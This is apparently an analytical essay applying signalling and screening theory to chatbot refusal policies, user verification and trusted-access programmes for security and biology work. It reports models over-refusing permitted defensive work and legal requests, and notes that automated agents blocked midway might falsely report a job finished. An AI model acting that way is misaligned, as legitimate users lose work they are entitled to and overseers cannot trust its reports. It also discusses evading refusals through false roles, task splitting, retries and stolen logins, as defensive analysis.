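A provider still has to decide which ratings lead to a refusal, and Linder and colleagues give three example policies without recommending any. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse a request to review a company's domain settings and suggest more secure ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they saw almost no way the reply could contribute to an attack. The other two policies would allow the request.

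Linder and colleagues depart from the threshold rule in one respect. They add up the benefit over all legitimate users but assess the harm from a single reply, reasoning that a few highly capable attackers cause most of the damage. This works if only one or two groups would ever misuse an answer, but it would understate the harm from an answer that thousands of small-time fraudsters could use. They mention the frequency of illegitimate use as a possible sixth dimension, which would supply the missing count of misuses.

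The obvious objection is that content alone cannot separate defenders from attackers. Irregular, where several of Linder's co-authors work, wrote in a 2024 article that defenders and attackers regularly use the same tools, "with only the operator's intention determining whether the outcome is beneficial or harmful". A company testing its own network and a criminal breaking into it may need the same program.

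The objection is correct, but it does not refute the proposal. The threshold rule requires the provider only to estimate H, B and q for a text, not to identify individual attackers, and the content helps in estimating all three. The objection is strongest when H and B are both large. Any single policy for such a text will either help some attackers or turn away many defenders, and the provider can do better only by learning something about the user. Account history or verified access might provide that information. The stated purpose might too, if honest users are more likely to give a convincing one, but a policy based purely on content ignores it.

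The provider benefits because nobody can change its decision merely by rewriting the introduction. Attackers can still divide a task into harmless-looking pieces, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge this limit of judging requests one at a time. They also relied on experts to produce the ratings by hand, and leave automatic rating to later work. The experts sometimes disagreed. Nobody yet knows how much over-refusal such a policy would prevent or how many attacks it would stop.

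### When users change the text

The threshold rule treats q as a fixed property of a text, but users choose what to send. Suppose a thousand malicious people and a million benign people send the same text, with B = 1 and H = 10,000 as before. Answering everyone causes a loss of 10 million and refusing everyone causes a loss of 1 million, so the provider refuses. The malicious users then switch to a second text, which gets them the same help and which 20 million benign people already send. Refusing this text would cause a loss of 20 million and answering it causes a loss of 10 million, so the provider answers.

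Each decision is right for its own text, but the provider is now worse off than if it had answered both. The malicious users have what they wanted, which causes a loss of 10 million, and the million benign users of text A have lost another million in total. Some of those benign users will also switch to text B, which recovers part of the loss and lowers q for that text. To choose well, the provider needs to know what q will be after both types have reacted to its policy, which depends on how easily each type can rewrite the request.

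## What stated purposes and persistence reveal about a user

The easiest way to rewrite a refused request is to add a reason for asking. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what dose of a common sedative is dangerous, and the chatbot refuses to answer. The user repeats the question and adds, "I am a nurse." A nurse may need the figure to keep a patient safe, but a poisoner could make the same claim.

The claim is a signal, and the provider uses it to revise its estimate of q, the share of malicious senders. Let m be the share of malicious users who make the claim and b the share of benign users who do. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate q′ satisfies:

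q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) × m/b

Suppose 1% of the people who ask about the sedative are malicious, B is 1, and H is 1,000. The refusal threshold is then about 0.1%, so the provider refuses the bare question. If 60% of benign users but only 3% of malicious ones say they are nurses, q′ falls to about 0.05%, and the provider should answer anyone who makes that claim. But the other malicious users would then do better to claim to be nurses too, so these shares would not last.

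### Why a free claim reveals nothing

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and the provider uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after any message that users actually send.

A separating equilibrium is impossible if anyone can make the claim without effort or risk. If only benign users said they were nurses, the provider would answer everyone who said so, and malicious users could get the answer by saying it too. The result is a pooling equilibrium, in which m/b is 1 and the provider's estimate stays at 1%, so it refuses everybody, including the nurses. If H were only 10, it would answer everybody, and the claim would be unnecessary.

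Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for an MIT course, that if the sender wants the same action whatever its type, every equilibrium is uninformative. This applies to a chatbot's users, who want an answer whatever their intentions. If one message gave them a better chance of getting an answer, they would all send it.

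Cheap talk can still be useful when the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on cheap talk, showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's may still give a rough version of the truth, such as the range in which a number lies. With chatbots, a stated role often affects how the model answers rather than whether it does. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental-health cases, written from the perspective of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to caregivers and patients, but only 66% of replies to clinicians. Most people have little reason to lie about their role here, since a worried parent gains little from a reply meant for a clinician.

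If no user ever sends a certain message, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the provider should believe about someone who does, and the definition of equilibrium allows any belief. So there is also an equilibrium in which nobody mentions being a nurse because the provider would treat the remark as suspicious.

### Claims that cost something

A signal can separate the types if one of them finds it harder to send. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, applied this idea to education. A degree can reveal ability to an employer even if it teaches nothing useful, because able workers find it easier to get.

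Let the answer be worth v to a benign user and V to a malicious one, and let the signal cost them c and C. The types separate if:

c < v and C > V

Only benign users then find the signal worth sending. With chatbots, the signal might be a professionally detailed description of the patient's case, which a nurse can write in a minute but an outsider would have to research. In the table, v is 1 and V is 4, and the other numbers are as before.

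| c | C | Who sends the signal | q′ after the signal | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Everybody | 1% | Refuses |
| 0.2 | 2 | All benign users and about 10% of malicious ones | 0.1% | Answers half the time |
| 0.2 | 6 | Benign users only | 0% | Answers |

The middle row is a partly separating equilibrium. A malicious user loses 2 by sending the signal and has an even chance of gaining 4, so breaks even on average. If more malicious users sent the signal, the provider would refuse everyone, and if fewer did, it would answer everyone, which would attract more malicious users. The provider loses an average of 0.99 per request, the same as if it refused everybody, because the harm done by malicious users cancels out the benefit to the nurses it answers.

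The provider could do better by committing to answer only 49% of these messages. Malicious users would then expect a small loss and stay away, while nurses would still find the signal worth sending. The provider's average loss would fall to about 0.5. This assumes that a user who is refused can't try again.

Making a request tedious for everybody can backfire, because the condition compares each person's cost with what the answer is worth to them. If the signal had a cost of 2 for both types, no nurse would send it, but a malicious user who was sure of an answer would. Costs can also change. An outsider can now ask another chatbot to write the case description, which might reduce C to almost nothing and return the provider to the situation in the first row. A nursing licence that the provider has checked is harder to fake.

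### Adding a detector

The provider may also have evidence that the user didn't choose to send. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to the cheap-talk game. The detector raises an alarm with probability β when the message is false (the true-positive rate) and α when it is true (the false-positive rate). The receiver updates its belief first on the message and then on the alarm or its absence. If both types of sender send the same message, only the second update can change the belief.

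A safety classifier can do this. Suppose 100,000 people ask about the sedative, all claiming to be nurses, and 1,000 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of malicious users (β) and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones (α) would let through 100 malicious users and 94,050 benign ones. About 0.106% of the people it let through would be malicious, which is just above the threshold, so the provider should refuse them as well, and the classifier would be useless. If β were 95%, the share would be 0.053%, and the provider should answer everyone the classifier didn't flag, including 95% of the benign users.

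Pawlick and colleagues also find that the receiver ignores the detector when one type is common enough. When neither type is that common, the sender's honesty depends on how the detector is set. They call a detector aggressive if β is greater than 1 − α, meaning its false-alarm rate is higher than its miss rate, and conservative if the reverse is true. When mistakes about either type are equally harmful, aggressive detectors lead to mostly truthful messages and conservative ones to mostly false messages.

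This last result doesn't carry over to chatbots, because in the model of Pawlick and colleagues both types of sender want the receiver to guess wrong. That suits their main example, a network owner who wants attackers to mistake decoy computers for real ones and real ones for decoys. But a nurse wants the provider to guess right. The updating rule still applies, and the provider may still be right to ignore a fairly good detector.

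Unlike a lie detector, a text classifier gives a nurse and a poisoner the same score if they send exactly the same words, so it helps only when malicious users tend to write something different. It may also fail to identify why a user lied. A frightened parent whose child has swallowed some pills might falsely claim to be a nurse, and the provider would still want to help.

Published tests mostly measure how well models tell dangerous content from harmless content, which is easier to label than intent. A common measure of a detector's quality is Youden's J, β − α, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that raises alarms at random. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for 19 models on biological research questions that varied in how dangerous the organism or protein was. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal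 rate, so refusing more often does not in itself make a model a better detector.

Asking a model to consider the purpose of a request can improve its J. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) instructed eight models to say whether a request would assist research misconduct before responding to it. Refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 2% to 6%, which raised J from 0.56 to 0.81. But the harmless requests asked for different help from the misconduct requests, so the study doesn't show whether the instruction would help when a nurse and a poisoner ask for the same dose information.

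False alarms can also be hard for outsiders to explain. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused ordinary medical school exam questions on anatomy and pharmacology. The study could not establish whether Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible.

A user's failure to state a purpose is not necessarily a bad sign if the provider has other good evidence about the user. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, extended Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge workers directly. Some able workers skip the costly signal, and the better-informed employers hire them anyway. A nurse with a long and ordinary account history might likewise see no need to explain why she is asking.

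### A medical chatbot based on a signalling game

Bimaj (2026) built a working version of this kind of model in *Balancing Safety and Information Disclosure in Medical Chatbots*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua. The chatbot estimates the probability p that a question comes from an attacker. It answers if p is below 0.39, asks the user to clarify if p is between 0.39 and 0.79, and refuses and suggests seeing a doctor if p is higher. If the chatbot can't ask for clarification, the rule is the same as the earlier refusal threshold, with r (the value of helping an honest user) replacing B and k (the damage from helping an attacker) replacing H.

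Bimaj sets r to 2 and k to 1, so wrongly refusing an honest user is twice as bad as helping an attacker. The chatbot should then answer even if 60% of the people asking are attackers. Those values may suit questions where a bad answer does little damage, but not the question about the sedative. With r at 1 and k at 1,000, the chatbot should refuse almost everything it now answers.

The formula for the value of a clarification also seems to swap two probabilities. It multiplies the benefit of serving honest users by the probability of an attacker, and the benefit of stopping attackers by the probability of an honest user. If they are swapped back, the chatbot should start asking for clarification at about 0.28 instead of 0.39.

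The estimates of p are a bigger problem. They come from ChatGPT, which scored questions by how adversarial they looked, so they don't measure what the people asking wanted. A poisoner who writes like a nurse would get a low score. Even judged by these scores, the classifier trained on them identified only 57% of the attacker questions, although 92% of the questions it labelled as attacks were labelled correctly.

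Clarification has the same weakness as the nurse's claim. Bimaj assumes that a first clarification is 70% effective and a second 20%, and describes both values as heuristic. If a false answer carries no penalty, an attacker can give the answer an honest user would give, and the effectiveness falls towards zero. Bimaj partly recognises this, noting that attackers can choose less suspicious questions and use the exchange to work out how much the chatbot will allow. But the cut-offs do not change when users adapt. Clarification is probably more useful for understanding a confused patient than for identifying a poisoner.

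### What a retry reveals

Retrying after a refusal is also a signal, whether or not the user means it as one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of refused users are malicious, and that 80% of malicious users and 30% of benign users retry. Out of 10,000 refused users, 80 malicious and 2,970 benign users would retry, so a user who retries has a 80/3,050, or about 2.6%, chance of being malicious. For a user who accepts the refusal, the chance is about 0.3%.

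A retry more than doubles the probability of malice in this example, yet 97 out of 100 people who retry are still benign. If every further retry were equally strong evidence, the probability would reach 6.7% after two retries and 16% after three, and would exceed 50% only after five. In practice, later retries are probably weaker evidence, because someone who has already tried three times is likely to be stubborn, whether benign or not, and a fourth attempt adds little information.

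Nobody has measured the 80%. The 30% is at least plausible, since Kireyev found a follow-up message in about 14% of refused conversations, and about two thirds of the British users who remembered a refusal had tried to get around one at some point. Benign users may even retry more often than malicious ones, because they know their request is harmless and assume the chatbot misunderstood. If 60% of benign users and 40% of malicious ones retried, a retry would lower the probability of malice from 1% to about 0.7%.

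Chatbots often refuse benign users. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from students who were defending computer networks in an official competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. All of the students were authorised to do this work, so a retry by one of them would not have been evidence of malice. How much a provider can learn from a retry depends on how often it wrongly refuses people.

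Users may also change how they retry once they know how the provider interprets retries. If the provider becomes stricter after a retry, a careful attacker can start a new conversation instead, so the retries it sees will come mostly from honest users. If it becomes more lenient, attackers will retry more. Because retrying takes little effort, it is weak evidence of a user's intent, much like an unverified claim to be a nurse.

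### How stated roles change refusals in practice

A provider that accepted such claims at face value would refuse nurses and lawyers less often than other people. Recent experiments have mostly found the opposite. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Among requests containing words associated with attacks, models refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't.

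Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request looked risky, which would explain part of the gap. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to remove the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so about 37% of the refusals disappeared. But in the story requests from WildChat, retrying a refused request unchanged succeeded about 36% of the time. The models and tasks were different, but chance could account for much of the improvement.

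Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They tested four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the usual randomness in replies turned off. They gave each model 1,000 harmless requests on topics such as violence and crime, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. In three of the models, these statements made refusals roughly 2 to 20 times as common. The fourth, Qwen 3, almost never refused either way. In two models, claiming a legal role caused more refusals than openly telling the model to ignore its restrictions.

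They repeated the test on 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments. The table gives some of their results alongside those of Campbell and colleagues and of Meguimtsop and Acuna, who added the user's personal motive to 39 requests for help with research misconduct.

| Study | Requests | What the user stated | Refused without it | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Network defence, three models | Authorisation | 11.6% | 21.8% |
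| Kucherenko and colleagues | Court texts in English, Llama 3.1 | Work for a supreme court | 18.8% | 69.0% |
| Kucherenko and colleagues | Court texts in French, Apertus | Work for a supreme court | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| Kucherenko and colleagues | Court texts in English, Gemma 4 | Work for a supreme court | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Meguimtsop and Acuna | Research misconduct, eight models | Personal motive | 55% | 63% |

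The increase in the last row is different because the models should have refused those requests anyway. An admitted motive can be evidence of bad intent, since honest researchers have no reason to invent a bad one. Meguimtsop and Acuna also replaced the stated aim of misleading readers with the more innocent aim of improving the document. Refusals fell from 44.2% to 41%, but with only 13 requests, the difference could easily be chance.

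Some weak evidence points the other way. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, found that models often complied with harmful requests that combined a claimed role with technical language. But about 81% of the harmful requests in the study included such a role, and Bugaud did not test the same requests without it, so the role's effect is unknown.

The company that builds a product on a model can also supply context, through standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative versions of these instructions on 36 of their biology questions. Refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points in the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points in the three models from other companies. The effect of a stated context can therefore depend heavily on the model.

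Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make false ones. In the game, this would be reasonable if m were larger than b, meaning that a larger share of malicious users than of honest users made the claim. None of these experiments measured either share. Kucherenko and colleagues point out that prompting guides commonly advise people to state their role. Honest professionals who follow that advice will keep doing so. Attackers who compare many wordings will probably notice sooner that the claim hurts their chances, and drop it. The claim would then become a sign of honesty, and a model that treated it as a warning would wrongly refuse honest users.

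## Sorting users by verification, access levels and effort

A provider can move first, before users explain themselves, by offering everyone the same choice between a restricted model open to all and a fuller model for people who prove who they are. A security engineer analysing malware would show her documents once, and the provider would store the result outside the conversation, where no message can alter it. Campbell (2026) asks for this kind of arrangement in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, with authorisation as a signal from the system and not just text in a prompt.

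Such a menu has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the option meant for a user be worth at least as much to them as leaving. The incentive constraint requires that each type prefer its own option to the one meant for the other type.

Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers use a chatbot for security work. A defender values the full model at 10, the restricted model at 4, and leaving at 0. Verification reduces her payoff by c. She is willing to verify rather than leave if 10 − c ≥ 0 (the participation constraint). But she can also use the restricted model without verifying, so she verifies only if 10 − c ≥ 4 (the incentive constraint), which means c is at most 6. An attacker gains 50 by moving from the restricted model to the full one. He pays C for false documents and passes with probability π, so he doesn't try to get verified if 50π < C.

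Defenders differ in how burdensome they find verification, partly because some strongly dislike handing over a passport. Suppose the burden is 1 for 70% of them, 5 for 20% and 8 for 10%. The last group, 990 people, would verify if the only alternative were to leave, but they choose the restricted model because it requires no verification and is good enough. An attacker does harm of 1,000 with the full model and none with the restricted model.

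At first, false documents cost 20 and work 30% of the time. An attacker's expected gain of 15 is less than that cost, so attackers don't apply. If the cost of forgery falls to 10, all 100 attackers apply and 30 get in. A stricter check would cut their chances to 10% but add 2 to every defender's cost.

| Policy | Defenders with the full model | Loss to defenders | Harm from attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
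| Full model for everybody | 9,900 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Restricted model for everybody | 0 | 59,400 | 0 | 59,400 |
| Menu, easy check, forgery costs 20 | 8,910 | 22,770 | 0 | 22,770 |
| Menu, easy check, forgery costs 10 | 8,910 | 22,770 | 30,000 | 52,770 |
| Menu, strict check, forgery costs 10 | 6,930 | 38,610 | 0 | 38,610 |

The strict check is worth having only when forgery is cheap. When forgery costs 20, the easy check already keeps every attacker out, and the strict one would only drive away another 1,980 defenders. If a competitor offered defenders a model worth 7 to them with no check, the 30% with higher verification costs would leave.

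### Documents, ordeals and audits

Documents screen applicants well when honest ones already have them and impostors would need time or accomplices to get them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals access to models with fewer blocks. It requires small firms that test clients' defences to provide a business registration at least a year old, a recent report, contract or client reference, and two testers with recognised certificates. An established firm can gather all this in an afternoon, but an honest firm that is only six months old can't meet the registration requirement.

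Requiring effort can also screen people. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, studied welfare programmes and called a burden with no benefit of its own that people must bear to qualify an "ordeal". If one applicant would gain 100 from a payment and another only 10, a tedious procedure whose burden on each equals a loss of 11 will keep out only the second. Ordeals work better when they are less of a burden to people in greater need. For example, an insurer might pay for treatment only in hospital, because most seriously ill patients would want to be there anyway.

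In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, the people who should get the payment also value it most, but this is often not true of access to a chatbot. An attacker who gains 50 from the full model would put up with an ordeal whose burden is 11, while a defender who gains 6 would not. Even in welfare, an ordeal may deter either the rich or the poor more. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, which reports a field experiment in 400 Indonesian villages, notes that time spent applying costs the rich more money but may be a greater hardship for the poor. Waiting is probably a bad ordeal for security work. A defender with an intruder in her network today has little use for an approval that arrives in two weeks, whereas an attacker may be able to plan ahead.

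Requiring effort is more useful when combined with vetting. If false documents worked only 1% of the time, any application that took more than 0.5 units of effort would deter an attacker who stood to gain 50 units.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also suggest offering help in a form that impostors value less. A programme that replaces part of a cash payment with basic housing takes little from poor recipients who would have rented such housing anyway, but it is less attractive to people with hidden incomes, who want better homes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar option for chatbots. Business customers can have the company's strongest model scan their code and suggest repairs, but they can't give the model instructions. This suits defenders, who mostly want repairs, better than attackers, who want a working way in.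 A list of flaws would still help an attacker somewhat, and Anthropic describes the risk as much lower rather than absent.

The third tool, an audit, checks a claim after the provider has accepted it. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model an agency that announces how often it will audit each kind of claim and penalises the liars it catches. In their two-type example, a low claim yields 1, a high claim yields 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the audit probability is p, a liar expects 2 − 4p, which is more than the honest payoff of 1 when p is below 1/4.

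When the agency audits exactly a quarter of high claims, lying and honesty are equally attractive. Das and colleagues assume that people then do whatever is worst for the agency, and call such people adversarial. The agency should therefore audit slightly more than a quarter of high claims. Its payoff jumps from 0.25 at the threshold to almost 1.875 just above it. Doubling the penalty would halve the number of audits it needs. The threshold doesn't depend on how many people are tempted to lie, which helps a provider that can only guess that number.

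A fixed audit budget can suddenly stop deterring false claims. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are entitled to the high payment, and the agency can afford 200 audits. If only those 500 claim it, each faces a 40% chance of an audit, and nobody else has a reason to lie. If all 1,000 claim it, the chance falls to 20%, which is low enough to make lying profitable. Das and colleagues prove that everybody claiming the high payment is an equilibrium whenever the budget is small enough, which in their example means at most 250 audits per 1,000 people.

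Their model is meant for benefit claims and loans, and it assumes that an audit always exposes a lie and that the penalty at least cancels what the liar gained. The second assumption is doubtful for chatbots. An attacker who gains 50 from an answer and loses an account worth 10 still gains 40 overall, even if the provider audits him every time. Audits are better suited to organisations with more to lose. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to name someone responsible for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Most must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. Customers therefore have a strong reason to audit their own staff.

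### Designing a test that applicants can fake

All these checks depend on evidence that the applicant supplies. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test for a designer who knows that applicants can falsify its inputs. Their main example is emissions testing, in which some car makers fitted devices that made their engines run cleaner only during the test. In their model, the designer announces the test before applicants act, every applicant wants approval, and a bigger lie takes more resources than a smaller one.

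Suppose a provider scores applicants from 0 to 100 on how suitable they are for access to a fuller model, and wants to approve everybody whose true score is at least 50. Applicants gain 10 units from approval and lose 0.5 for each point they fake, so nobody would fake more than 20 points. If the pass mark is 50, everybody with a true score of 30 or more gets in.

A pass mark of 70 gives the provider the result it wants. Someone at 55 adds 15 false points at a cost of 7.5 and passes. Someone at 45 would need 25 false points, which would cost 12.5, and gives up. Many successful applications now contain exaggerations, but only from people the provider wanted to approve. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and they prove that an optimal test has to induce it. If the provider kept the mark at 70 and stopped all exaggeration, it would reject everybody between 50 and 70.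 However, an applicant at exactly 50 gains nothing overall, because the false points needed to pass cost as much as approval is worth.

When faking is easier, the designer also has to accept some wrong approvals. If each false point reduces an applicant's gain by 0.18, someone at 49 who fakes a perfect 100 loses 9.18 but still comes out 0.82 ahead. The optimal test then sets the pass mark at 100 and gives that person an 8.2% chance of approval for honestly reporting 49. That chance is worth as much to them as faking, so they have no reason to fake. It shrinks for lower scores and reaches zero at about 44. If faking is easier still and applicants are unsuitable on average, the best test must also reject some suitable people at random.

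A test that takes no effort to fake is useless, like the unverified claim to be a nurse, unless the designer can detect faking and discount suspicious results. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their work in writing, which takes almost no effort to fake. But it also tells them that links to public registries or certificate directories will speed up the review, and that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic gives applicants who fall short of a higher access level the lower one they qualify for. This can serve the same purpose as the 8.2% chance without a lottery, because people who already have useful access gain less by faking the qualifications for a higher level.

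### A proposal for access controls

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that the verification a user needs should depend on the topic. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what verification each one requires. In biology, basic knowledge might be open to everybody, gene-editing instructions might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. A classifier would identify the category of each answer as the model produced it, and the system would check whether the user had the required credential. In borderline cases, the system could answer but keep a more detailed record.

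Refusing these questions by default would make it harder to split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, because users would need credentials for the pieces too. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. Even a badly calibrated system that required verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only an estimated 0.85% of queries, based on Claude usage data. The checks would fall unevenly, since a virologist might face them all day while most other people never would.

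Wybitul argues that access controls can reduce over-refusal but not increase it, as long as providers demand verification only for requests they would otherwise refuse. Users can still accept the refusal, and now have another option. The argument holds for those requests, but a verified tier makes it easier for a provider to justify restricting the open model further, because it can tell anyone who complains to apply. Verification could also make the system less safe, since an impostor who passes the check gets answers that a refusal would have withheld. Wybitul replies that providers can make verification strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries, but strict checks also lead some defenders to drop out.

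### Trusted access programmes in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built menus of roughly this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February that based access on identity and trust, with an invitation-only level for teams that needed more. In April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also released a version of its model that is less likely to refuse legitimate security work.

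Anthropic had a single level of access until October 2026, when it introduced three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
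| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, organisations must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level, as does any request with a stated malicious intent.

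The biology programmes are narrower. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model that the company offered to qualified US businesses in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI accepts only organisations, and their purpose in using the model must fit their institutional mission. Anthropic still blocks professional biology questions in its Fable models. It is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and has enrolled the first participants.

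The published results are mostly about how much people use these programmes. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November 2026, reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in a month. Heavy use shows that some defenders find verification worthwhile, but not how many attackers got through or how many defenders gave up. Anthropic says that high demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access past two weeks, so some of the wait is due to a backlog rather than a deliberate test of applicants' patience.

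Delays from vetting matter more if defenders' advantage is temporary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. Once attackers can get similar help elsewhere, an impostor who passes the check does less additional harm, so strict vetting is harder to justify.

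### The cost of wrongly refusing defenders

The study by Campbell and colleagues, in which models refused 12.2% of the student defenders' requests, gives some idea of what happens to defenders when a provider has no way to recognise them. Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
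| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the others, but the words were probably not the main cause. When Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from suspicious words and claims of authorisation, they did little better than chance (0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Predictions from a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks, as defensive requests often do.

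Software flagged the refusals by searching for typical phrases, and the 12.2% includes vague replies that avoided useful detail as well as flat refusals. The figure also doesn't measure damage, since a student could reword the request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders. A program that is refused help halfway through repairing a network might leave it exposed and still report that the job is finished. They add that attackers can avoid refusals by choosing models without safeguards.

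The models tested in the study predate these access programmes. Three of the four tasks refused most often are close to work that Anthropic now lists under Defense Access, so verification could help with them. But Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. Repeating the study with verified accounts would show how many of the refusals remain.

### Privacy, exclusion and stolen credentials

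Verification links a real name to everything a person asks. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging systems that hide personal details. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so it can monitor for misuse. Some organisations are already exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on infrastructure they control. This will help large customers more than independent researchers, who still have to trust the company. A researcher who doesn't trust it is one of the defenders with a verification cost of 8.

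Vetting can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their intentions. Wybitul notes that some countries don't issue the certificates a provider might ask for, and suggests working with regional authorities and approving people manually in the meantime. Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof from different sorts of organisation, but nobody on its free plan can apply. According to an October version of the page for its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that the applicant could be forced to hand over access. A well-run security firm may be unable to change that risk. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, but it offers relief only to selected institutions, so an independent biologist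 may have access only to the restricted model.

Stolen credentials create a different problem, because the provider verifies the person who applied, who may not be the person typing. An attacker who buys a stolen login doesn't need to forge a company. The login could cost far less, and even the strictest document check wouldn't change its price.

Providers respond by making stolen access harder to use and less valuable. Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at login, and for the higher levels this must resist phishing. Until 15 December 2026, access keys (the codes that let programs use the model) for Defense Access must expire within seven days, and after that no access keys are permitted. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users at the higher levels, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose the extra access until it is back within the limit, which discourages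 sharing. These measures do little about employees who misuse their own logins, so for that the provider has to rely on background checks, monitoring and the employer's fear of losing access.

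## How repeated and adapted attempts add up

On any access level, a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of getting past the refusal policy, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% moves that point to the 693rd attempt. Most people would give up before then, but a program could keep going.

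If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting an answer, persistence matters more than intent. When malicious users try 100 times and benign users accept the first refusal, 63% of the malicious users get the answer, compared with 1% of the benign users.

The attempts have to be independent. If a chatbot always gave the same reply to the same message, 100 identical attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one.

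### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every request. Suppose half of all forbidden requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts only about 43% of requests have succeeded, since ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.43. After 1,000 attempts the figure has levelled off at 50%, whereas a uniform 1% would give almost 100%. Whenever p varies between requests, using its average in the retry formula overstates the effect of repetition.

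An attacker can also learn from failures. In this example, 88% of the requests that have failed 100 times are hopeless, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen from 1% to 0.23%. An attacker who understands this will change the request instead of repeating it.

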